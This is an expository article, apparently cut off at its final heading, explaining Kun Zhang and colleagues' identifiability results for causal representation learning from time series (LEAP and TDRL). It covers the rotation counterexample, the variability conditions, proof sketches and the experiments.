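# Kun Zhang's identifiability theory for causal representation learning from time series

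## Why hidden causes cannot be recovered from unordered data

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out, from recorded data such as images or sensor readings, which unrecorded quantities produced the data and how those quantities influence one another. Kun Zhang, who has held posts at Carnegie Mellon University and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), studies when the data contain enough information to make the answer unique. With Weiran Yao and others, he gave conditions under which this holds for time series in two papers, usually known by the names of their methods. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAP, and *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2022) introduced TDRL.

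Zhang points out in MBZUAI's *More than meets the eye* (2024) that the pixels in a photograph don't cause one another. They reflect light and the arrangement of objects, so their causes lie outside the pixels themselves. Zhang's interest in these hidden causes is scientific. Viruses and gravitational waves were hidden causes until people discovered them, and such discoveries let people "directly manipulate and make use of more things in the world", Zhang says in an interview with Johnson in *Peacocks Eating Ice Cream*. Zhang dreams of an automated platform that takes in observations and proposes which entities should exist, how to measure them and how to manipulate them.

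Identifiability guarantees matter for intervention. A forecaster can use any internal variables that predict well, but someone who means to intervene on a proposed entity needs it to correspond to one thing in the world. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* that identifiability makes isolated interventions on single causal variables possible.

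### The setup

Take a video of a ball drifting about in front of a fixed camera. At time step $t$ the ball has a horizontal position $z_{1t}$, a vertical position $z_{2t}$ and an apparent size $z_{3t}$. These are the latent variables: they generate the data, but nobody records them. What the camera records is a frame $x_t$, which for a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers. An unknown mixing function $g$ turns the one into the other:

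$$x_t = g(z_t).$$

Yao and colleagues assume that $g$ is injective, meaning that two different states of the ball never give the same frame. A ball that rolls behind a wall violates this assumption. Speed is not included as a latent variable because a single frame does not show it. The rule of motion can still account for speed if it uses the ball's positions in the previous two frames. For a video of balls on springs, LEAP uses positions as latent variables and lets them depend on the previous two time steps.

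The rule of motion is the transition. Each latent variable is a function of some earlier latent variables, its parents, and of fresh noise:

$$z_{it} = f_i(\text{parents of } z_{it},\ \epsilon_{it}),$$

with noise terms that are independent of one another. Given only the frames, the task is to get back the $z$'s and the arrows between them.

### What counts as recovery

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a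 standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. More tosses or a better estimator cannot distinguish these two settings, because under this model they give the same distribution of tosses.

For the ball, complete identifiability is too much to ask. Nothing in the frames fixes whether position comes in metres or in the cube of metres, or which coordinate should carry the number 1. LEAP and TDRL therefore use a weaker definition. Let $\hat g$, $\hat f$ and $\hat p_\epsilon$ be a learned mixing function, transition and noise distribution. The latent variables are identifiable if

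$$p_{\hat g,\hat f,\hat p_\epsilon}(x) = p_{g,f,p_\epsilon}(x) \ \text{ everywhere} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat g = g\circ T\circ \pi,$$

where $\pi$ reorders the latent variables and $T$ applies an invertible function to each one separately. In words: any model that reproduces the distribution of the recordings has the right latent variables, up to their order and the scale on which each is measured.

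Knowing each latent variable up to its own invertible transformation is enough to identify the causal arrows between them. If influences reach back one step, an arrow from $z_{1,t-1}$ to $z_{2,t}$ appears as a dependence between the two that persists once the other latent variables at $t-1$ are known. Transforming each variable separately preserves every such conditional dependence or independence because no information is lost, just as a position can be recovered from its cube. The direction of the arrow is known because the later variable cannot cause the earlier one. This all requires that no further hidden quantity influences two of the latent variables at once (causal sufficiency) and that no latent variable influences another within the same time step.

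The definition compares whole distributions, so it assumes an infinitely long recording and a perfectly fitted model. It does not cover how much video is enough or whether training a neural network will reach the right fit.

### The rotation

Suppose we shuffle the frames, so that each is an independent draw and the order carries no information. We also keep the ball's size fixed and assume the two positions are independent. The following construction produces a false pair of latent variables that no statistical test on the frames can distinguish from the true pair.

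Write $F_i$ for the cumulative distribution function of $z_i$ and $\Phi$ for that of the standard normal. Convert each variable to a standard normal, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back:

$$a_i = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(z_i)),\qquad b_1 = \frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt 2},\quad b_2=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt 2},\qquad z'_i = F_i^{-1}(\Phi(b_i)).$$

The rotation in the middle step mixes $a_1$ and $a_2$ without changing their joint distribution. The joint density of two independent standard normals is proportional to $\exp(-(a_1^2+a_2^2)/2)$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so $b_1$ and $b_2$ are also independent standard normals. Converting them back gives $z'_1$ and $z'_2$, which are independent and have the same distributions as $z_1$ and $z_2$.

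If both positions are uniform between 0 and 1, a ball at $(0.9,\ 0.5)$ gets the false coordinates $(0.82,\ 0.82)$. Moving it straight up to $(0.9,\ 0.9)$ changes them to $(0.50,\ 0.97)$, so a change in one true coordinate changes both false ones. Yet if $h$ is the map from true to false coordinates, the mixing function $g' = g\circ h^{-1}$ turns the false coordinates into the same frames. Any other rotation angle also works, except multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap or flip the axes, so there are infinitely many false coordinate systems.

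For normal variables under linear mixing, this is the "factor rotation" problem of factor analysis. If the variables are non-Gaussian, linear mixing can be undone, because a sum of independent variables is closer to normal than its parts, so a mixture can be recognized by the shape of its distribution. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this fact. Nonlinear ICA, the recovery of independent latent variables from a nonlinear mixture, cannot, because a nonlinear function can give each variable a distribution of any shape, as the conversions to and from the normal distribution above do.

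Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. They published a fuller account in 1999. For any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, their construction gives a function of both that is independent of $x_1$, such as the rank of $x_2$ among all cases that share the same $x_1$. This is in one way worse than the rotation because, as Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner point out in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), any observed variable could pass for an independent component if independence is the only criterion. In the video, the brightness of a single pixel would qualify as a hidden cause.

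The same obstacle arose again in machine learning research on disentanglement, the search for representations in which each coordinate tracks one factor of variation. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for two or more independent latent variables with any density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. The rotation is one of these maps. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. That is about what one would expect if entangled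 and disentangled models can score equally well on the training objective. But the theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, and Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure a method could exploit.

Most experiments in this field rely on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), and the rotated pair also shows how to read that score. Researchers compute the absolute correlation between every true latent variable and every recovered one, match them one to one to maximize the total, and average over the matches. In LEAP, Yao and colleagues use Pearson correlation for linear processes and Spearman's rank correlation for nonlinear ones, where a recovered variable may be a distorted version of the true one. Perfect recovery gives an MCC of 1. The pair rotated by 45 degrees still scores about 0.69 with rank correlation, even though both coordinates are thoroughly mixed, so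 an MCC of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the hidden causes were recovered correctly. Because the calculation requires the true values, it can be used only on simulations and annotated recordings.

### Labels, time and the independence assumption

Shuffling the frames discards information that work on nonlinear ICA has used since 2016. One option is to attach a label $u$ to each observation, such as the session it came from, and assume that the latent variables are independent within each labelled group. An incorrect pair of recovered variables must then be independent in every group to go undetected. Suppose the two latent variables are normal with variance 1 in the first group. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives another independent pair, so this group alone cannot rule out the rotation. If the first variable has variance 4 in the second group and the second still has variance 1, the rotated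 pair has a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ there and is ruled out. Zhang's lecture slides, *Causal Representation Learning*, state that independence alone is too weak, but independence conditional on such a label is strong enough. This requires the groups to differ in sufficiently many ways.

Time-contrastive learning (TCL), which Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced in 2016, cuts a time series into segments and labels each observation with its segment number. The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) also accepts other labels, such as an object's class, if the latent variables, given the label, follow an exponential-family distribution such as the normal.

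Zhang expects the groups to differ in a helpful way because causal systems consist of modules. In the abstract of a talk, *Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang (2024) derives from this modularity that changes are minimal and independent. For example, when the wind picks up, the ball's sideways motion changes but gravity does not. A false coordinate that blends sideways and vertical motion would make one small change in the world look like several coordinated ones. This is a substantive though plausible assumption about nature, and it needs a precise mathematical form before a theorem can use it.

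The other option is the order of the frames. Permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), from Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2017, trains a network to tell real successions of observations from permuted ones. SlowVAE, from David Klindt and colleagues in 2020, builds in the idea that from one frame to the next most things barely move while a few jump. Its transition density for each latent variable is proportional to

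$$\exp(-\lambda\,|z_{i,t}-z_{i,t-1}|^{\alpha}),\qquad \alpha<2.$$

In that formula, $z_{i,t}$ depends only on its own past. TCL, PCL and iVAE also assume, in one form or another, that the latent variables do not influence one another. This assumption may be adequate for a single drifting ball, but when two balls are joined by a spring, it rules out the interaction one wants to find.

A small linear example shows how badly this can go. Let the displacements of two coupled balls follow

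$$z_{1,t} = 0.5\,z_{1,t-1}+0.4\,z_{2,t-1}+\epsilon_{1,t},\qquad z_{2,t} = 0.4\,z_{1,t-1}+0.5\,z_{2,t-1}+\epsilon_{2,t}.$$

Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the displacements depends on its own past with coefficient 0.9. Subtracting them shows that the difference depends on its own past with coefficient 0.1. If the noise terms are normal with equal variance, the sum and the difference, which physicists call normal modes, are independent series. A method that assumes independent latent variables can therefore fit the recording perfectly with these two series and find no influence between them. The original coupled equations fit the data equally well, so this result comes from the independence assumption.

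With non-Gaussian noise the ambiguity disappears, at least under linear mixing. The sum and the difference of two independent non-Gaussian noises are uncorrelated but still dependent, which gives the false description away. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2011), in *A General Linear Non-Gaussian State-Space Model*, proved a general result of this kind for the model

$$x_t = A z_t + e_t,\qquad z_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{L} B_\tau z_{t-\tau}+\epsilon_t.$$

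Here the matrix $A$ mixes the latent variables, the matrices $B_\tau$ describe how they influence one another over $L$ past steps, and $e_t$ is measurement error. As LEAP restates the theorem, the model is fully identifiable if the noise $\epsilon_t$ and the error $e_t$ are independent of each other and over time, and at most one component of $\epsilon_t$ is Gaussian. LEAP also lists a nonsingular transition as a standard assumption of this earlier work. The latent variables may influence one another freely. Zhang and Hyvärinen estimated the model in two steps, first finding the subspace of the latent processes from the temporal information and then separating the processes using non-Gaussianity. They applied it to world stock indices and magnetic recordings of brain activity.

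This theorem does not apply to video, because a pixel's brightness is not a linear function of the ball's position. The brightness changes when the ball arrives and changes back when the ball leaves. Nonlinear ICA had only begun to allow latent variables to influence each other. According to the comparison in TDRL, *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) allows causally related latent processes, but only with linear relations between them. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was not yet clear how temporal structure could help when both the mixing and the influences are nonlinear.

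## LEAP: recovery when the noise changes between regimes (2021–2022)

LEAP (from "latent temporally causal processes") gives conditions for recovery for two kinds of process. If the noise changes from one stretch of data to another, the transition can be almost any smooth function. If nothing changes, the transition has to be linear and the noise has to be non-Gaussian. In both cases the mixing function is nonlinear, unknown and the same throughout the recording.

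### Theorem 1: nonlinear transitions and changing noise

Suppose every frame is labeled with its regime $u$, such as calm or windy weather in the video of the ball. Theorem 1 uses the same injective mixing function $g$ and transitions $f_i$ as the previous section, with all parents in the previous $L$ time steps. The $f_i$ stay the same in every regime, but the noise distributions $p_{\epsilon_i\mid u}$ may change with $u$ in any way. Within each regime, the noise terms are independent of one another and over time.

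The theorem also needs the noise to change enough, a condition known as sufficient variability. Let $H_t$ be the latent states over the previous $L$ steps, and let $q_i(z_{it}\mid H_t,u)$ be the log density of the $i$-th latent variable given that past and the regime. Collect the slopes and curvatures of these $n$ functions in one vector of length $2n$:

$$w(z_t,u)=\left(\frac{\partial q_1}{\partial z_{1t}},\dots,\frac{\partial q_n}{\partial z_{nt}},\ \frac{\partial^2 q_1}{\partial z_{1t}^2},\dots,\frac{\partial^2 q_n}{\partial z_{nt}^2}\right).$$

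The latent variables are identifiable if, for every $z_t$, there are $2n+1$ regimes $u_0,\dots,u_{2n}$ such that the $2n$ differences $w(z_t,u_l)-w(z_t,u_0)$ are linearly independent. This condition requires seven regimes for three latent variables and 17 for eight.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner introduced this condition and regard it as the only assumption of their theorem that is neither weak nor natural. They applied it to time series in which each component depends only on its own past. The condition still holds in LEAP, where latent variables influence one another, because every influence takes at least one time step. For example, two balls joined by a spring move together, but once their past positions are known, only the new noise in each ball's motion is uncertain, and those noises are independent.

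### The proof

If a learned model reproduces the distribution of the recordings in every regime, then each learned state $\hat z_t$ corresponds to exactly one true state, $z_t=h(\hat z_t)$, because both mixing functions are injective and produce the same frames. The task is to show that $h$ only reorders the variables and transforms each one separately.

The past frames determine both the true past states and the learned ones, so the two models must agree about the next state given the past. Changing variables from $z_t$ to $\hat z_t$ multiplies the density by the determinant of the Jacobian $J_h$, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial z_{it}/\partial\hat z_{jt}$. In logarithms,

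$$\sum_i \hat q_i(\hat z_{it}\mid \hat H_t,u)=\sum_i q_i(z_{it}\mid H_t,u)+\log|\det J_h(\hat z_t)|.$$

Now differentiate with respect to two different learned variables, $\hat z_{jt}$ and $\hat z_{kt}$. Each term on the left contains only one current learned variable, so the left side vanishes. What remains is

$$0=\sum_i\left(q_i''\,a_i+q_i'\,b_i\right)+c,\qquad a_i=\frac{\partial z_{it}}{\partial \hat z_{jt}}\frac{\partial z_{it}}{\partial \hat z_{kt}},\qquad b_i=\frac{\partial^2 z_{it}}{\partial \hat z_{jt}\,\partial \hat z_{kt}},$$

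where $c$ comes from the determinant. The quantities $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c$ depend on $h$ but not on the regime. Subtracting the equation for regime $u_0$ from the equation for regime $u_l$ therefore removes $c$:

$$\sum_i\Big(\big[q_i''(u_l)-q_i''(u_0)\big]a_i+\big[q_i'(u_l)-q_i'(u_0)\big]b_i\Big)=0,\qquad l=1,\dots,2n.$$

These are $2n$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns, whose coefficients are the entries of the difference vectors. Since those vectors are linearly independent, every $a_i$ and $b_i$ must be zero.

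If $a_i=0$ for every pair $j\neq k$, no row of $J_h$ has two non-zero entries. Since $J_h$ is invertible, each row has exactly one non-zero entry, and no two rows have theirs in the same column. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that these entries cannot change columns as the state varies, because $J_h$ would have to become singular at some point during the change. Each true latent variable is therefore an invertible function of a single learned one.

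The subtraction works only if $h$ is the same in every regime, so the mixing function cannot change between regimes. This algebra doesn't use the assumption that the transition stays fixed, but LEAP still makes that assumption. Yao and colleagues listed influences that change between regimes as future work.

### When is the variability sufficient?

The condition is easier to judge with numbers. Take a single latent variable that ignores its past and consists of normal noise with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its log density is $-(z-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, so

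$$w=\left(-\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma^2},\ -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With one latent variable there is nothing to disentangle, so this example shows only the arithmetic. The condition asks for three regimes and two independent differences:

| Mean | Variance | $w$ | Difference from the first regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $(-z,\,-1)$ | |
| 1 | 1 | $(1-z,\,-1)$ | $(1,\,0)$ |
| 0 | 1/2 | $(-2z,\,-2)$ | $(-z,\,-1)$ |

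For every value of $z$, neither difference is a multiple of the other, so these regimes satisfy the condition. If the mean instead stays at 0 and the variances are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the differences are $(-z,-1)$ and $(-3z,-3)$, and the second is three times the first. Adding more regimes that differ only in variance doesn't help, because changing the variance always moves $w$ along the same line. With eight latent variables, variance changes give at most eight of the 16 independent directions required.

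Two remarks in LEAP's appendix seem to contradict each other on whether a change in variance alone satisfies the condition. For normal noise, a calculation shows that it does not. For other noise distributions, a new variance can change the slope and the curvature in different proportions, so whether the condition holds depends on the distribution.

Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a general version of the negative result. If the label acts on each latent variable through a single parameter of an exponential family, the vectors span at most $n$ directions and the condition cannot hold. They also remark that normal distributions with changing mean and variance are too simple, but this conflicts with their criterion, which requires only that the derivative vectors for $z$ and $z^2$ not be proportional. Those vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(2z,2)$, so this family satisfies the criterion, as the table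 shows.

The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown it to be necessary, so recovery may still be possible when only the variances change. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved that independent normal sources can be recovered in this case, given $n+1$ suitably different regimes and a model from the same family. Changes in the mean alone are not enough for normal sources. If two independent normal variables have variance 1 in every regime, rotating them by 45 degrees gives another independent pair with variance 1 and different means, so the two pairs cannot be told apart however many regimes are observed.

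In LEAP's setting, influences between latent variables can actually help, because they let the past do some of the work. Let $z_{it}$ equal a prediction $m_i$, computed from the past, plus normal noise whose variance changes with the regime. If the inverse variances change in $n$ linearly independent ways, the subtraction in the proof gives, for each $i$,

$$a_i+(z_{it}-m_i)\,b_i=0.$$

The map $h$ does not depend on the past, so this must hold for every value that $m_i$ can take. Two different values force $b_i=0$, and then $a_i=0$. With this variation in $m_i$, $n+1$ regimes suffice. LEAP's stated condition does not use this variation because it holds the past fixed while comparing regimes. TDRL, its successor, has a weaker condition that uses the past directly.

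### Theorem 2: linear transitions and fixed noise

Theorem 2 needs no regimes. It assumes

$$z_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{L}B_\tau z_{t-\tau}+\epsilon_t,\qquad p(\epsilon_{it})\propto\exp(-\lambda_i|\epsilon_{it}|^{\alpha_i}),\qquad \alpha_i<2,$$

with noise terms that are independent of one another and over time. An exponent of 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and an exponent of 2 would give the normal distribution. At least one of the matrices $B_\tau$ must have full rank. SlowVAE uses noise of the same kind.

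The proof reduces the problem to a linear one by showing that the learned latent variables can only be linear mixtures of the true ones, up to a constant shift. Zhang and Hyvärinen's 2011 theorem then implies that the true variables can be separated.

One way to see why the nonlinearity disappears is to show that $h$ preserves distances. Suppose there is one lag and all noise terms in both models share an exponent $\alpha$ of at least 1. Given the past, the density of $z_t$ peaks at the predicted state $m=Bz_{t-1}$ and falls as $\sum_i\lambda_i|z_{it}-m_i|^\alpha$ grows. Because $B$ has full rank, every possible state is the exact prediction from some past, so the highest density any past can give a state is the same for all states. The same is true of the learned model if its transition also has full rank. Comparing these peaks shows that $|\det J_h|$ is constant, so $h$ takes each learned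 prediction to the true prediction and preserves distances of this kind between any two states. By the Mazur–Ulam theorem, such a map is linear apart from a shift.

The same picture explains the limit on the exponent. At $\alpha=2$, with suitable scaling, the curves of equal density are circles, which rotation leaves unchanged. At $\alpha=1$ they are diamonds with their corners on the axes. Rotating a diamond by 45 degrees gives a square with sides parallel to the axes, so that rotation would not fit the data.

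A low-rank transition breaks the argument. Consider

$$z_{1t}=0.9\,z_{1,t-1}+\epsilon_{1t},\qquad z_{2t}=\epsilon_{2t},\qquad z_{3t}=\epsilon_{3t}.$$

Only $z_1$ depends on its past. The other two are fresh noise at every step, so the order of the frames carries no information about them. The rotation from the previous section therefore applies to this pair, even though its noise is non-Gaussian.

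### How LEAP estimates the latent variables

LEAP uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data. The encoder infers latent variables from the frames, and the decoder serves as $g$. Training maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood of the data, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes latent variables that are improbable under a prior distribution.

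The prior is where the theory enters. An ordinary variational autoencoder uses the same prior for every observation, often a standard normal distribution, and so cannot rule out the rotation. LEAP's prior instead depends on the past and, for Theorem 1, on the regime. It runs the transition backwards: from the current value of a latent variable and the past states, it computes the noise $\hat\epsilon_{it}$ that must have occurred. The density of the current state then follows by a change of variables:

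$$\log p(\hat z_t\mid \hat H_t,u)=\sum_i\left[\log p(\hat\epsilon_{it}\mid u)+\log\left|\frac{\partial\hat\epsilon_{it}}{\partial\hat z_{it}}\right|\right].$$

In the linear case, the noise is the encoder's output minus the model's prediction. Each of the two coupled balls from the previous section keeps 0.5 of its own displacement and picks up 0.4 of the other's. If their displacements were 1 and 2, the model predicts 1.3 and 1.4. If the encoder now outputs 1.5 and 1.2, the noise must have been 0.2 and −0.2, and the prior scores those two numbers.

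The formula adds the noise terms' log densities, which is correct only if the terms are independent. LEAP therefore trains another network to distinguish the computed noise from a copy in which each component has been shuffled separately, and penalizes the encoder when that network succeeds. If the encoder mixes two latent variables, their noise terms will generally be dependent, so the penalty discourages mixing.

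Training by likelihood avoids a weakness of earlier methods that learn by classification, which can classify accurately without unmixing the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues showed this with data in which a single variable was enough to tell the segments apart. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not unmix the sources, while their likelihood-based method, iVAE, recovered them. They also proved that iVAE finds the right answer in the limit of infinite data if the encoder can represent the true posterior distribution and the optimization reaches the best possible value. Neither condition is easy to check in a deep network, so experiments are needed to check whether training succeeds.

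### The experiments

The simulated processes have eight latent variables, with influences from up to two time steps back. Yao and colleagues report high MCCs and correct causal skeletons, meaning the network of influences without their directions, for both the linear and the nonlinear process. Methods that ignore the past or assume independent sources failed on these data. In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to test their contribution, the MCC ranged from 0.446 for the most reduced version to 0.983 for the full one. The lowest score does not indicate partial success, because thoroughly mixed coordinates can score about 0.69.

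With eight latent variables, Theorem 1 requires 17 regimes. The team tested LEAP with 20 regimes and with 15, which is fewer than the theorem requires, and concluded that LEAP "does not strictly need more than 2n+1 regimes". Information from past time steps is a likely reason, but a good score in one simulation doesn't establish a lower threshold.

Yao and colleagues also broke the assumptions on purpose:

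| Process | Broken assumption | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Influences change between regimes | Partial recovery |
| Linear | Low-rank transition | Partial recovery |
| Linear | Latent variables affect one another within a time step | Distorted results |
| Linear | Normal noise | Distorted results |
| Nonlinear | No change between regimes | Nonstationarity is necessary |

The results for low rank and normal noise are what the theory predicts. Effects within a time step hurt recovery because the latent variables are then no longer independent given the past, and later methods had to handle these effects another way. The conclusion in the last row is too strong, because a failed run shows only that LEAP did not recover those latent variables from that process. TDRL later gave conditions under which nonlinear processes can be recovered without any regimes.

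Two video data sets allow a comparison with known latent variables. KiTTiMask consists of pedestrian outlines taken from street scenes, and its latent variables are the position and size of each outline. These vary independently, which suits SlowVAE, and it did only slightly worse than LEAP. The mass-spring videos show simulated balls connected by invisible springs, so the balls' positions are known and influence one another. LEAP beat the methods that assume independent sources or don't use time. This result is more informative because it tests LEAP's distinguishing feature, its ability to handle latent variables that influence one another. But both video tests use the linear model of Theorem 2, so the only evidence for Theorem 1 from data with known latent variables comes from simulated numerical data.

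The third data set, recordings of human movement from Carnegie Mellon University's motion-capture collection, has no ground truth. Yao and colleagues instead varied one latent variable at a time and watched how the reconstructed body moved. LEAP encoded the movement with three latent variables, while the comparison method used eight, and its transitions were smooth. They attribute the smaller number to letting the latent variables influence one another. That may be right, but the three variables could still be mixtures of the true causes, even if they produce plausible walking.

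## TDRL: recovery from the influence of the past (2022)

LEAP's main theorem compares regimes while holding the past fixed, whereas TDRL compares different pasts. A ball that was at the left edge of the frame a moment ago has a different distribution of next positions from one that was at the right edge. Each previous state can therefore serve as a regime, and an ordinary recording contains thousands of them. They need no labels, because the previous frame determines the previous state. If the past influences the present in a rich enough way, one process with unchanging rules is enough for recovery.

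### Theorem 1

Yao and colleagues keep most of LEAP's model: an invertible mixing function, smooth transitions of any form, independent noise, and no influence within a time step. They drop the regimes. Let $q_i(z_{it}\mid z_{t-1})$ be the log density of the $i$-th latent variable given the previous state. For each $i$, collect two vectors with one entry per past variable:

$$v_i=\left(\frac{\partial^2 q_i}{\partial z_{it}\,\partial z_{1,t-1}},\dots,\frac{\partial^2 q_i}{\partial z_{it}\,\partial z_{n,t-1}}\right),\qquad \mathring v_i=\left(\frac{\partial^3 q_i}{\partial z_{it}^2\,\partial z_{1,t-1}},\dots,\frac{\partial^3 q_i}{\partial z_{it}^2\,\partial z_{n,t-1}}\right).$$

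The vector $v_i$ measures how the past changes the slope of the log density, and $\mathring v_i$ measures how it changes the curvature. LEAP's condition was based on how the same slopes and curvatures differ between regimes.

Suppose an invertible encoder turns the frames into $n$ variables $\hat z_t$ that are independent of one another given $\hat z_{t-1}$. By Theorem 1, each learned variable is an invertible function of a single true one if, for every $z_t$, the $2n$ vectors $v_1,\mathring v_1,\dots,v_n,\mathring v_n$ are linearly independent as functions of $z_{t-1}$. This means that the only fixed weights that make their weighted sum zero at every previous state are all zeros. A single previous state is not enough to establish this, because $2n$ vectors with $n$ entries each are always linearly dependent.

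The proof starts like LEAP's. Write $z_t=h(\hat z_t)$. Because the learned variables are independent given the past, differentiating their joint log density with respect to two of them, $\hat z_{jt}$ and $\hat z_{kt}$, gives the same equation as before:

$$0=\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial^2 q_i}{\partial z_{it}^2}\,a_i+\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial z_{it}}\,b_i\right)+c.$$

Here $a_i$ is the product of two entries in row $i$ of the Jacobian $J_h$, $b_i$ is a second derivative of $h$, and $c$ comes from the determinant. LEAP removes $c$ by subtracting one regime from another. TDRL differentiates with respect to a past variable $z_{l,t-1}$. The quantities $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c$ describe $h$ at the present moment and do not depend on the past, so $c$ drops out. Doing this for every $l$ leaves

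$$\sum_i\left(a_i\,\mathring v_i+b_i\,v_i\right)=0\quad\text{at every previous state.}$$

Linear independence forces every $a_i$ and $b_i$ to be zero, so each row of $J_h$ has exactly one non-zero entry, as in LEAP's proof.

The argument extends to influences that reach back several steps. The *Supplement to “Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning”* shows that the condition need only hold at one of the lags. But if a latent variable does not depend on the past, $v_i=\mathring v_i=0$ and the condition fails. If no latent variable depends on the past, the order of the observations carries no information.

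### Why normal noise defeats it, and what repairs it

Take the two coupled balls again and rotate their displacements by 45 degrees. The noise in the new coordinates has covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{\sqrt2}\right)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\epsilon_1-\operatorname{Var}\epsilon_2}{2}.$$

If the noise terms are normal with equal variances, the covariance is zero and the rotated noises are independent. The past only shifts the means, so the rotated coordinates are also independent given the past, and we cannot distinguish them from the true ones using the recording. In terms of the theorem, the log density of additive normal noise has constant curvature, so $\mathring v_i=0$. Yao and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for any rotation and any transition function, however nonlinear.

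With noise variances of 4 and 1, the rotated noises have covariance 1.5, so the rotation can be detected. Recovery still fails, because halving the first displacement before rotating makes both variances 1 again, and the rotation can then no longer be detected.

The repair is to let the variances depend on the past. Suppose that each ball is jostled harder the farther it was from rest, so that $\operatorname{Var}\epsilon_{it}=1+0.12\,z_{i,t-1}^2$:

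| Previous displacements | Noise variances | Covariance after rotating | Covariance after halving the first displacement and rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 5 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each candidate passes after one past and fails after the other. Multiplying the displacements by constants $d_1$ and $d_2$ before rotating works only if $d_1^2\operatorname{Var}\epsilon_1=d_2^2\operatorname{Var}\epsilon_2$ after every past, and no constants achieve that when the ratio of the variances changes with the past. If the past scaled both noises by the same factor, the rotation would still pass.

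This calculation excludes only linear impostors. Corollary 1 deals with the nonlinear ones. It assumes that $z_{it}=m_i+\sigma_i\epsilon_{it}$, where $\epsilon_{it}$ is standard normal and the past determines both the prediction $m_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$. With $p_i=1/\sigma_i^2$ and $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the previous state, the two vectors are

$$\mathring v_i=-\nabla p_i,\qquad v_i=\nabla(p_i m_i)-z_{it}\nabla p_i.$$

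(The printed corollary is missing a factor of 2 in one term.) The condition of Theorem 1 then holds exactly when the functions $p_1,p_1m_1,\dots,p_n,p_nm_n$ and the constant 1 are linearly independent. The jostled balls satisfy this condition, but it fails for a process whose past affects the variances and not the predictions, for the same reason that changes in variance alone failed LEAP's condition when the noise was normal.

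Yao and colleagues argue that a randomly chosen transition density has only a slim chance of violating the condition, and add in the supplement that real noise is very unlikely to be perfectly normal. They are probably right, but noise made up of many small disturbances tends to be close to normal. A wrong rotation then fits almost as well as the correct one, and it could take a very long recording to tell them apart.

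### Linear processes with non-normal noise

Corollary 2 returns to linear transitions, with noise density proportional to $\exp(-\lambda|\epsilon|^\beta)$. It requires $\beta>2$ and $\beta\neq3$. LEAP's linear theorem has the same family of densities with an exponent below 2, so the results complement each other:

| | LEAP, Theorem 2 | TDRL, Corollary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | Below 2 | Above 2, except 3 |
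| Shape compared with the normal | Sharper peak, heavier tails | Flatter top, lighter tails |
| Stated condition on the transition | Full rank at one lag | Every latent variable has a parent |

Both ranges exclude the normal distribution, whose exponent is 2. TDRL's range comes from the derivatives. The entries of $v_i$ scale as $|\epsilon_i|^{\beta-2}$ and those of $\mathring v_i$ as $(\beta-2)|\epsilon_i|^{\beta-3}$. At $\beta=2$ the second expression vanishes. At $\beta=3$ it is constant apart from its sign, and the proof no longer works because it distinguishes the vectors by how they vary. For the Laplace distribution, with exponent 1, both vectors are zero wherever they exist, so Theorem 1 does not cover this case, which LEAP handles.

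The condition in the last cell of the table is too weak. The proof takes the $2n$ functions to be linearly independent because they have different arguments, but that doesn't guarantee independence. Let $\beta=4$ and let two latent variables both depend only on the same past variable. All four functions are then polynomials of degree at most two in that variable, and any four such polynomials are linearly dependent. Recovery may still be possible in this case, but Theorem 1 does not establish it. Requiring a transition matrix of full rank, as LEAP already does, fixes the proof.

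### When the dynamics change as well

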